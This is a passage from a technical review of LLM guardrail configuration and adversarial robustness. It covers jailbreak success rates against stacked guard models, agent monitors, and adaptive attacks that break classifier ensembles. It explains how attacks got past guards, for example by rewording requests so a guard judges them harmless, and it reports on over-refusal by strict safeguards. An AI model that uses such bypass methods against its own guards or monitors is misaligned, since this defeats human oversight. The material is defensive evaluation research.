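The paper highlights a fall in malware success from 48% to 38% when "strict" filtering is added to the model without snippets. "Mild" filtering gave 44% in the same test, even though it blocks everything that "strict" filtering blocks. The difference between the two filters is three prompts out of 50, so it is probably noise.

The snippets had little effect on jailbreaks. With "mild" filtering, the jailbreak success rate was 90% for 14 of the 16 snippet combinations and 88% for the other two. The filter modes also differed little in delay, since filtering took about 0.1 seconds and generating an answer took seven to nine seconds.

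The 90% figure is doubtful because the same classifier both filtered and judged the answers. In "mild" mode, the filter had already replaced every answer with an estimated probability of 0.5 or more. If the judge used the same threshold, all the remaining "successes" were refusals that the classifier flagged because of the harmful prompt, and the true jailbreak rate could be far lower. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the measurements share the classifier's blind spots, and recommends a separate judge or human evaluation.

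The measure for harmless prompts has a similar flaw. Abdulkadir treats it as a proxy for excessive refusals, but it was highest when there was no filter to refuse anything. Refusing a harmless prompt tends to lower the measure, so the search objective may reward the refusals it was meant to discourage.

### Choosing safeguards stage by stage

Luo and Han compare 19 attacks and 15 defences. Their attacker sends single prompts and sees only the text of the replies. A harmful request counts as jailbroken if any attempt within a fixed budget succeeds, so the success rate depends heavily on the budget. On Vicuna, an older open model, 58% of the test requests succeeded within five attempts and 98% within 80, even without an attack. Luo and Han therefore give attacks of the same type the same budget.

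If an attack's success rate is A without a defence and A′ with it, the defence's attack reduction is

average over attacks of (A − A′) / A

Utility is the rate at which a judging model prefers the system's answers to ordinary instructions over those of a reference model, corrected for length. The selection has four steps:

1. Sort the attacks into five families and run them on six undefended models. Keep the most effective attacks from each family. Luo and Han dropped one family because it did worse than plain requests on the newer models, which left five attacks.
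2. Measure utility with each defence and with combinations of defences from the same stage. Among combinations of the same size, keep the four that lose the least utility.
3. Run the five attacks against these configurations on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. At each stage, choose configurations that favour security, utility or low memory use.
4. Combine the chosen configurations across stages, again keep the four with the best utility for each number of stages, and attack them.

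The study took about 2,200 GPU-hours and led to three recommendations:

| Priority | Safeguards | Attack reduction | Change in utility | Parameters | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard and GPT-OSS-safeguard on the input, a self-reminder, then Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the output | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
| Utility | Prompt Guard and GPT-OSS-safeguard on the input, Llama Guard and WildGuard on the output | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
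| Efficiency | Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the input | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

The self-reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and the other safeguards are models that classify prompts or exchanges. Luo and Han measured utility on Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, not on the two models they attacked, so each row combines results from different systems.

Removing GuardReasoner from the security option cuts the added delay from 2.16 seconds to about zero and lowers attack reduction by only 0.7 points, to 96.7%. Utility is a point worse without it, at −10.2%, but that difference is probably noise, since an extra output guard can only block more answers. This makes the small utility gaps between the three recommendations hard to interpret.

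An attacker who chooses the best attack could also succeed more often than the averages suggest. Against the efficiency option, the ReNeLLM attack still succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5, even though average attack reduction was 86.7%. The highest remaining success rate was 20% for the utility option and 7% for the security option. Ranking configurations by their worst result would separate the three options much more clearly.

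Luo and Han then tested the recommendations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful requests that mostly didn't appear in the first set. Attack reduction stayed high:

| Priority | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100.0% | 96.3% | 7.6% and 8.0% |
| Utility | 92.3% | 96.1% | 8.0% and 7.2% |
| Efficiency | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% and 1.2% |

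On GPT-5.4-mini, no attack succeeded on more than two of the 200 requests under the utility option, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 43 under the efficiency option. The two options still have similar average security scores because the formula uses percentage reductions, and some attacks hardly worked on the undefended model. One of them succeeded on only four requests, so the single success that remained under the utility option counts as a reduction of just 75%.

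The efficiency option refused the fewest harmless prompts but lost the most answer quality, 6.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.1% on Gemini. A search would therefore choose a different option depending on whether it measured usefulness by refusals or by answer quality. The refusal test uses prompts that look harmful, so its rates probably overstate refusals in ordinary use.

### Comparing pairs of guards with independence

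The results for individual guards allow a rough check of whether their failures are independent. On the output, Llama Guard alone reduced attack success by 67.0% and WildGuard alone by 70.8%. If their failures were independent, the pair would leave 0.330 × 0.292 = 9.6% of the original attack success, a reduction of about 90%. The measured reduction was 83.7%. Other combinations also fell short of the reduction expected under independence. Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the input achieved 87%, compared with an expected 91%, and the two-guard input and output stages of the utility option achieved 94.6%, compared with an expected 97%.

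This calculation uses figures averaged over five attacks and two models, so it mixes easy attacks with hard ones. Luo and Han's detailed results allow the same calculation for each attack. The table gives the remaining attack success as a share of its original level, averaged over the two models:

| Attack | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 5% | 18% | 1% | 4% |
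| DSN | 16% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| Refusal | 4% | 8% | 0.3% | 2% |
| SeqBreak | 97% | 63% | 61% | 56% |
| ReNeLLM | 43% | 39% | 17% | 11% |
| Average | 33% | 29% | 16% | 16% |

The average calculated this way matches the measured result almost exactly. The shortfall in the first calculation comes mainly from SeqBreak, which both guards handle badly. A designer who knows only each guard's average performance can't see that they share this weakness.

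The match is partly luck, because the pair lets through several times as much as independence predicts for the first three attacks and less for the last two. The repeated attempts may explain the last two results. An attacker with 36 or 80 attempts may get one prompt past Llama Guard and a different one past WildGuard, but must get a single prompt past both to beat the pair. Independent guards should therefore do better than the table's prediction, which makes the poor results on the first three attacks stronger evidence against independence.

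Alotaibi and Ahmed got a worse result from assembled systems, as none of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member. Choosing guards that use different information may help. Cunningham and colleagues combined a small external classifier with a probe, a detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. The pair stopped far more attacks than either alone, while combining two external classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the small classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

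### What stage-by-stage selection can miss

In their third step, Luo and Han attacked 12 input-guard configurations, 8 prompt changes and 13 output-guard configurations. Choosing at most one from each stage gives 1,604 combinations that span two or three stages, and they attacked eight of these in their fourth step. Testing one configuration with all five attacks takes about 30,000 attempts over 100 requests and two models, so testing every combination would take about 48 million.

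The results include a clear interaction between stages, which makes the shortcut unsafe. On its own, the self-reminder hardly affected SeqBreak, which still succeeded on 96% of requests to Vicuna and 98% of those to GPT-3.5. A search that scored the self-reminder only on its own effect on SeqBreak would have discarded it. With the security option's input and output guards but no self-reminder, SeqBreak succeeded on 19% and 15% of requests. Adding the self-reminder cut these rates to 5% and 6%.

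The order of defences within a stage also matters. In-context defence puts examples of refusals into the prompt. Applying it before the self-reminder reduced attacks by 30.5% and utility by 13.9%, compared with 21.9% and 9.7% in the opposite order.

The selection removes configurations with low utility before testing the rest against attacks, so some strong combinations may never have been tested. Luo and Han prefer this ranking to a fixed limit on lost utility because they consider such a limit hard to justify when the measure of answer quality is relative. But a configuration can miss the top four by a fraction of a point even if it would have stopped many more attacks.

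Luo and Han also chose the five attacks by their success on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks suited to particular defences. Prompt Guard stopped two of the five attacks completely but had no effect on ReNeLLM, and its average reduction across the five was 54.0%. A different selection could have given a much higher or lower figure. Testing all 19 attacks against every defence would have taken too many resources, and even that wouldn't show what happens when an attacker designs a new attack for the chosen combination.

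Small differences between the finalists are also unreliable. The utility option's two input guards stopped the Adaptive attack completely when used alone, but 3% of requests got through after Luo and Han added output guards, even though extra guards shouldn't let more attacks through. The automatic judge is another source of error, since it agreed with the researchers' labels on only 90% of a sample of answers from defended models.

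### Limits instead of weights

A weighted objective lets a search trade safety for convenience at a fixed rate. With Abdulkadir's weights, and before any rescaling, a configuration can make up for four more percentage points of malware success by lowering the measure for harmless prompts by 16 points. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, set a limit instead. They use a general-purpose language model as a guard and search for the instructions p that

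maximise U(p), subject to R(p) ≤ α

U is the share of harmless requests that the guard lets through, R is the share of attacks it misses, and α is the highest R that the designer accepts.

Nobody knows R exactly, and a search that tests many prompts may pick one that was merely lucky. Their simpler method, CPS, corrects for this:

1. Generate N candidate prompts from training data.
2. Test each one on separate data, and calculate an upper limit for its miss rate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ/N.
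3. Discard every candidate whose upper limit exceeds α.
4. Return the remaining candidate that lets through the most harmless requests, or none if no candidate is left.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the upper limits hold at once, so the winner's true miss rate is at most α. This guarantee requires more test data. To certify a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a single prompt must catch 59 out of 59 attacks. If the search considers 20 prompts, each must catch 117 out of 117. Optuna's trials in Abdulkadir's study used ten malware requests each, and a perfect score on ten requests is compatible with a true miss rate of 26%.

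CPS can fail if none of the original candidates is good enough, so a second method, CRISP, keeps writing new ones. In each round, a language model loosens the best certified prompt to let through more harmless requests, and tightens the most promising uncertified prompt to block more attacks. Reusing the test data to guide the rewriting would normally invalidate the guarantee. CRISP prevents this by revealing only limited information about the test results, and stops when its allowance runs out. The selected prompts stayed within the chosen limits on held-out data covering prompt injection, leaks of system prompts and disclosure of sensitive information.

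The guarantee accounts for sampling error but not for weak attacks. It assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test data, and an attacker who rewrites prompts until one gets through breaks that assumption.

Other searches limit false alarms instead of missed attacks. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), an AI agent rewrites the guard's prompt to maximise the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs accepted, while keeping false alarms at or below 1%. The agent can't change the code that calculates its score, and the tuning data are separate from the final benchmarks. *Lattice* (2026) lets the designer choose weights for recall (the share of harmful content caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). The configuration it reports has a false alarm rate of 10%. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. At that false alarm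 rate, a guard that catches every attack has a precision of 91% if half of all requests are attacks, but 9% if one in a hundred is.

### Thresholds depend on the test and on other settings

Even a single threshold can be hard to tune. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that blocks a prompt if its harmfulness score reaches a threshold. On one benchmark, the system answered few harmful prompts across a wide range of thresholds. On a second benchmark, where the harmful prompts were less obvious, it answered substantially more of them as the threshold increased. A designer who tuned the filter on the first benchmark alone could unknowingly choose a threshold that was far too permissive. *RISA* (2026) also found that one hand-picked refusal threshold couldn't replace calibrating each protected model separately.

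Settings can also interact. The cascade in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* passes a case to a slower stage if its score is within a chosen margin of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, it passes on cases that score between 0.10 and 0.20. With a margin of 0.15, the range is 0 to 0.30, which included most samples in the toxic-language test and raised the delay from 58.6 to 74.5 milliseconds. That margin worked well for the other categories, so the search has to tune the threshold and the margin together.

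### Searching over safeguards for agents

A safeguard on an agent that uses tools can do harm by interrupting its work as well as by refusing requests. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) compares five sets of rules for tool use. The three loosest prevented no violations, and agents completed 35.6% of tasks under them. The fourth had a prevention rate of 59.7%, but agents completed only 13.3% of tasks. The strictest raised the prevention rate to 68.1% and lowered task completion to 6.7%. Both of the stricter sets had a false block rate of 6.7%, so a search that counted only false blocks would have missed most of the drop in task completion.

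*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures safety and task completion together as Safe Success, the share of test cases in which the agent finishes the task and the attack fails, so a safeguard that stops every action scores zero. The search covers three parts of the software around an agent: a trigger that decides which actions to check, a monitor that assesses them, and a feedback component that corrects the agent or its context. It first tests a few changes to each part separately and produces a guide to their effects. An AI agent then uses the guide to change one part per round, for up to ten rounds, and the search keeps the version with the highest Safe Success.

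Liu and colleagues test the complete system after each change, so their search can detect interactions that stage-by-stage selection misses. It can still get stuck if an improvement requires changing two parts at once. Every case in the search contains an attack, so the score doesn't directly measure how often the safeguards disrupt ordinary work.

Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed hand-designed safeguards and a search that treated the software as a single piece. On SHADE-Arena, one of three benchmarks, the unprotected agent scored only 16.1% on Safe Success. The best design depended on the attack type and the monitor model. Performance fell when they reused a guide made for one monitor with another.

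## Re-evaluations of ensembles with adaptive attacks

The robustness reported by a paper or a search can fall sharply when another researcher studies the finished defence and writes an attack for it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as a persistent cycle in research on image classifiers, and notes that adversarial training has held up but has limits. For language models, Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that their adaptive attacks got past most of the published defences they tested, many of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

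He et al. broke small combinations of defences in 2017. Later ensembles seemed more promising because they used new training methods or combining rules, and most came with a test that showed high robustness.

### Ensembles that run every member

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, three of which were ensembles. One was ADP, which trains three networks to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues had reported that ADP had 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

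Two odd results suggested that the original attacks were too weak. At a limit of 0.02, ADP scored 30.4%, more than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network. PGD also tended to do worse than a version of the same attack that starts from the unaltered image, although random starting points normally help. Pang and colleagues had used only ten small steps. Tramèr and colleagues took the released networks and strengthened the attack bit by bit:

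| Attack on ADP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten PGD steps, as in the first test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, from three starting points | 7% |
| Boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. But more and larger PGD steps account for 38 of the 48 points, so the first test failed mainly because it stopped too soon. Pang and colleagues had used several attacks, but three of them were nearly identical and shared the same flaw.

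Since ADP has no measurable robustness by itself, adversarial training probably supplied nearly all of the 36.1% that Li and colleagues measured for the two combined.

Another ensemble uses error-correcting codes. It assigns each class a string of zeros and ones, trains one classifier to predict each digit, and picks the class whose string is closest to the outputs, so a few wrong digits shouldn't change the answer. Its designers reported 57% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255, and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. A limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier can tell which of ten classes a grey square came from, so the attack must have been failing.

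Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code, which squashed each classifier's output into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice. This made the gradients numerically unstable. Attacking the raw outputs instead lowered accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, used five starting points for each, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step. This lowered accuracy to below 5%.

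The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a vote among three networks, one that stores its numbers at full precision and two that use only two to four bits. Its designers reported 13.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.1, using 40 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps against the average of the networks' predicted probabilities and found 1.5% accuracy at a limit of 0.031. Accuracy at 0.1 can't be higher than that, because the larger limit permits all the same changes. The attack worked even though the average isn't the right target, since an attacker can win the vote by fooling any two of the networks.

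### Ensembles that draw one member

Pinot and colleagues tested BAT, their random mixture of an adversarially trained network and a second, weaker one, with adaptive PGD. This attack follows the gradient of the expected loss over the random draw, which is standard practice for random defences. But *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the expected loss can be the wrong objective to maximise.

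To see why, suppose both members are linear classifiers with perpendicular boundaries, and an image lies 0.8 from each boundary. The attacker may move the image by up to 1. Moving it straight towards either boundary fools that member, so the attack succeeds half the time. Adaptive PGD follows a mixture of both gradients and can settle on the diagonal, which brings the image only 0.71 closer to each boundary. This fools neither member, so the ensemble looks perfectly robust on that image.

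Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that adaptive PGD can miss adversarial examples in this way. Their own attack, ARC, always finds one if it exists, provided that the members are two-class linear classifiers and all start out correct. For neural networks, ARC is only an approximation:

1. Start with the member that the ensemble draws most often.
2. Treat this member as linear near the current image, and estimate the distance and direction to its closest decision boundary.
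3. If the boundary is within reach, add enough movement in that direction to fool the member.
4. Keep the new change unless it raises the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble.
5. Do the same for the other members, and repeat the whole round for a fixed number of steps.

ARC looks at how many members a change actually fools, weighted by their probabilities, while adaptive PGD looks only at the average loss. For pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the results were:

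| Network | Single adversarially trained network | BAT, adaptive PGD | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Dbouk and Shanbhag measured all these figures themselves; the original paper had reported 55%. Each pair seems 9 to 15 points better than a single network under adaptive PGD, but is 3 to 6 points worse under ARC. When they varied the odds of drawing each network, the ensemble was always most robust under ARC if it never drew the second one.

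Running adaptive PGD for longer wouldn't have exposed the problem. With ten random restarts, the ResNet-20 pair kept 63.0% accuracy, slightly more than the 61.1% it kept after one run. Restarts find input changes with a higher expected loss, but those changes can fool fewer ensemble members. For ADP, by contrast, running the original attack with more and larger steps was enough.

The flaw also affects training methods that make the members' gradients point in different directions, such as GAL and TRS. These methods can raise the score under adaptive PGD simply because the averaged gradients become less useful to the attacker.

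Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, drawing each with equal probability. Attacks on one member rarely transferred to the others, which stayed about 87% accurate. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under adaptive PGD, close to that of a single adversarially trained network, but only 14.9% under ARC. Because the members were equally likely to be drawn, 14.9% accuracy means that on average 2.55 of the three were wrong on each attacked input. The low transfer was therefore misleading, because changes that fool several members were common but an attack on one member isn't designed to find them.

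### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds an ensemble out of a single network. The defence copies the image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour, and feeds the stack to a ResNet-152. Small classifiers attached to the network's inner layers each predict a class. The idea is that an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the predictions from earlier layers unchanged.

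A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. In the released code, the final score for a class is its third-highest value across the layers, so one overconfident layer can't determine the outcome by itself.

The paper claimed about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result was comparable with the top three models on the RobustBench leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 result was about five points better than the best model there. Attacks on the network also produced images with recognisable features of the target class, which suggested that its gradients were meaningful.

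Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code. The larger models behind the highest claims weren't public, so their own AutoAttack run gave 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 72%. They then used two existing checks for gradient masking. In the first, they plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, mostly caused by the random changes to the input. In the second, they rebuilt the network's last layer so that every test image must have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one only 60% of the time.

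The attack that broke the defence used only known techniques:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, further changes to the steps, and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
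| Best of this and a second adaptive attack, for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, leaving CrossMax out of the gradient computation gave the largest single drop, 21 points. The attack still had to fool the full defence, including CrossMax, but its gradients were far more useful without it. CrossMax was supposed to resist attacks, but it had mostly hidden the gradients from attackers. AutoAttack failed here much as it did on the tuned random-transformation defence.

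These figures come from 100 images per data set, so the standard error is about three points, which is small compared with drops of 34 and 51 points.

The first version of this re-evaluation reported a robust accuracy near zero, but its attack contained a serious error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit of 8/255 to each round separately, so the total change to an image could reach 160/255. Fort found the mistake in December 2024, and the researchers acknowledged it and corrected their results. For the corrected PGD attack, they saved the altered images to disk and verified them with a separate program, a check that would have caught the original error.

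Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, replied to the faulty version. He tested a stronger model that uses all 54 layers, kept his attack within the limit, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the corrected 14% because the models and attacks differ. Both figures are far below the original 48% and the roughly 43% of the best earlier model.

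Fort also argued that some successful attacks change what people see. He showed a lecture audience altered images of a house and the sea, with a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly chose "road" and "mountain", as the model did. If this is common, the standard limit on image changes is too high, and robust accuracy counts some reasonable answers as errors. But two images can't show how common it is, and a short list makes agreement more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that the changes in some of their own altered images had a recognisable meaning, while others didn't seem to.

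### Searching for the attack

None of these re-evaluations of deterministic ensembles or of CrossMax needed a new kind of attack. The work lay in choosing and combining known techniques, which is a job that an automatic search can partly do. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a search. It chooses among eight attacks, their settings and many loss functions, and it can also alter the copy of the network from which it computes gradients:

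1. Try removing each suitable layer of the network, or replacing its gradient with an approximation, and keep the version that gives the strongest attack.
2. Test 64 attacks on 100 images, using the tree-structured Parzen estimator to pick promising ones.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images, and repeat until one attack is left.
4. Drop the images that this attack fools, and search for another attack on the rest, until there are three.

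An attack counts as successful only if it fools the original defence. On ten of 24 defences, the search lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, the results were similar, but the attacks it found were usually faster. On five leading adversarially trained models, the two methods' results differed by at most 0.08 points. The large gains came on defences that hide gradients, add randomness or try to detect attacks, where standard attacks are most likely to fail.

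Giving the attack search more compute can greatly lower the measured robustness of a defence. One adversarially trained network, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, had 64.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.6% under the attack found by the normal search. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.7%. That search took nearly 26 hours, and the attack it found took another 38 hours to run.

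Yao and colleagues also ran their search on ADP. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, AutoAttack reduced ADP's accuracy to 4.1% and the search reduced it to 3.9%, so by then a standard tool was enough to show that ADP was weak. The search took almost four hours on one GPU. At that rate, scoring 100 candidate ensembles of the same size would take more than 16 days.

The results were mixed compared with attacks that experts wrote by hand. The search reduced one detector-based defence to 26.9%, below the 31.6% that its designers had found with their own attacks. Against another defence, the search reached only 2.3% when the researchers withheld an existing attack that had reached 0.16%. The search can combine known attack components in new ways, but people have to supply those components.

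Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, use a simpler search called AutoAE. It chooses only which attacks to run and for how many steps. Let Q(E) be the share of images that at least one attack in the set E fools. AutoAE starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack a, with t steps, that maximises

[ Q(E + (a, t)) − Q(E) ] / t

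AutoAE stops adding attacks when none of them helps or the next one would exceed a limit on total steps, which was 1,000 in the experiments. It favours attacks that succeed where the others fail. Suppose attack 1 fools 40 of 100 images in 100 steps, attack 2 fools 45 in 150, and attack 3 fools 30 in 100. AutoAE picks attack 1 first because it fools the most images per step. If attack 2 would then fool only 6 more images and attack 3 would fool 10 more, AutoAE picks attack 3 next, even though it fools the fewest images by itself.

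Adding an attack to a set of attacks never fools more additional images than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the finished set fools at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, as many images as the best possible set with the same total number of steps. With no limit on total steps, the expected number of steps needed to fool every image is also at most four times the minimum.

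The first guarantee is loose. If the best set of attacks would leave a defence with 50% robust accuracy, AutoAE could leave up to 68% and still satisfy it. The guarantee also covers only the available attacks and the defence and images used to build the set. Liu and colleagues built one set for changes limited per pixel and another for changes limited in ℓ2 norm, each using an older adversarially trained network. They then reused these sets on 45 leaderboard models, and AutoAE lowered the best known robust accuracy for 29 of them. The improvements over AutoAttack were mostly tiny. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models tested with per-pixel limits, the largest was 0.46 points and 17 were below 0.1, while the largest overall was 3.3 points.

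Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, apply a similar greedy rule to attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. One run of such an attack gives robust accuracy at every limit on the size of the change, because an image counts as robust at a given limit if the smallest change that fools the model is larger than that limit. Their search divides a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among attacks, random restarts and target classes. Each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one query. AutoAttack can use up to 7,566 queries in comparable tests.

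Scionis and colleagues score a set of attacks by how closely its curve matches the one from running every attack in the pool at full length, with 100% as a perfect match. They built the sets on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, their set scored at least as high as AutoAttack on all 13 defences for the ℓ1 norm, on 12 for ℓ2, and on 10 for ℓ∞. For ℓ∞, the differences ranged from −0.18 to +0.95 percentage points. The scores depend on the pool, so a set that scores 99% may still be far from the true worst case. AutoAttack's scores are less exact because they had to estimate its curve from ten separate limits.

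The curves matter for choosing a defence even where the attacks are about equally strong. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 limit, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking. A configuration search that uses one limit may therefore return a defence that is far from the best at another.

| Search | What it can change | When it runs | Cost | Gain over AutoAttack |
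|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Attacks, settings, losses, parts of the network | For each defence | 40 minutes to 26 hours per defence | 3 to 51 points on 10 of 24 defences |
| Liu and colleagues | Attacks and steps | Once per type of limit | About half the GPU-hours of an earlier evolutionary search | Usually below 0.1 points, at most 3.3 |
| Scionis and colleagues | Attacks, restarts, target classes and queries | Once per type of limit | 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image when used | Better match to the pool on most held-out defences |

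The two reusable sets suit adversarially trained models, for which AutoAttack is already close to the best known result. Only the search by Yao and colleagues can alter the defended network, the step that mattered most against CrossMax on CIFAR-10. Even that search might have missed the right alteration, because it removes an operation only if the output has the same shape as the input. It could drop CrossMax's two subtractions but not the final selection across layers. Someone would have to add "replace the combining rule with an average" to the list of possible moves, which would be an obvious addition for a tool meant to test ensembles.

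### A defence-aware test by the designers

Koziak and Guo (2026) attacked their own defence, SAFER, before publishing it in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. SAFER protects classifiers that keep adjusting to new, unlabelled images after deployment, for example when the images change from photographs to sketches. An adversarial image is especially harmful to these classifiers because they may learn from it and then misclassify later images too.

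SAFER makes several randomly altered copies of each image and passes them and the original through the same network. It measures how well the network's internal features for each version agree with those for the others, averaged over a batch of images. It then drops the version that agrees least and averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree more. The alterations to every copy include blurring or another filter that weakens fine detail. Koziak and Guo therefore expect the filters to remove most of the attack from the copies, so that SAFER identifies the original as the outlier and drops it.

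The main tests used adversarial images that the researchers prepared in advance on a separate model, so the attack did not account for SAFER. Across three data sets, SAFER made existing adaptation methods more resistant to these images. Its advantage was smaller in the test where the attack did account for it.

SAFER's design may explain this. An attacker who knows about the altered copies can average gradients over random alterations, as in expectation over transformation, and favour broad changes that survive blurring. The copies may then agree on the wrong answer, in which case SAFER would give them more weight and dropping the original input would no longer remove the attack.

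## Measurements of whether defences fail together

An adaptive attack shows how weak a combination of defences is, but not whether its members share weaknesses. Designers add a second safeguard hoping it will catch what the first one misses, usually because the two mechanisms look different. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this assumption on seven safeguards around a language model. They distinguish three meanings of "failing together" that earlier work had often confused.

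### Three meanings of failing together

Suppose an attacker wants answers to ten harmful requests from a model with safeguards A and B.

| Question | Test | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the same requests reachable past either safeguard? | Attack A and B separately, with different prompts | 6 requests get past A and 6 past B, 5 of them the same |
| Do both fail on the same prompt? | Show those 12 successful prompts to both safeguards | No prompt gets past both |
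| What gets past the assembled pair? | Search for new prompts against A and B together | 4 requests get past the pair |

In this example, A and B are vulnerable on nearly the same requests, but each stops every prompt written for the other. The formula for joint failure applies only when both defences are tested on the same prompts, and it gives zero there. An attacker who searches for prompts that beat both defences can still get four requests past the pair.

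That search might find nothing for another pair with the same first two results, because whatever gets a prompt past A might always trigger B. The order of the safeguards can also matter if one of them rewrites the prompt. So none of the three results can substitute for another.

### Seven safeguards under two attacks

The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because they could only study shared failures if the safeguards sometimes failed. They repeated the experiment on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily.

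Two of the seven safeguards are filters, one for text to which the model assigns low probability and one for unusual tokens. Two are probes, one on a middle layer of the model and one on an early layer. The other three are a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and answers, a refusal-priming prompt that gives the model extra safety instructions, and a perturbation aggregator, which is a version of SmoothLLM, a method that randomly changes copies of the prompt. The researchers set the filters and probes to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions.

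Both attacks took account of the safeguard they faced. One was a genetic search, which repeatedly varies its most promising prompts. The other used a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote its prompts. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per request, and the rewriting attack tried 24. Each attack made 300 attempts per safeguard, three on each of 100 harmful requests. The last column of the table shows refusals on 100 harmless requests.

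| Safeguard on Vicuna | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
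| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model cut the success rate of the genetic search from 74% to 3%, but the rewriting attack, which reworded requests so that the guard classified them as harmless, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The guard was almost useless against this attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the attempts failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The refusal-priming prompt had no effect on the genetic search but was the best of the seven safeguards against the rewriting attack. A configuration search that used only one of the attacks would therefore pick the wrong safeguard for the other.

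### Pairs of safeguards and a baseline without any

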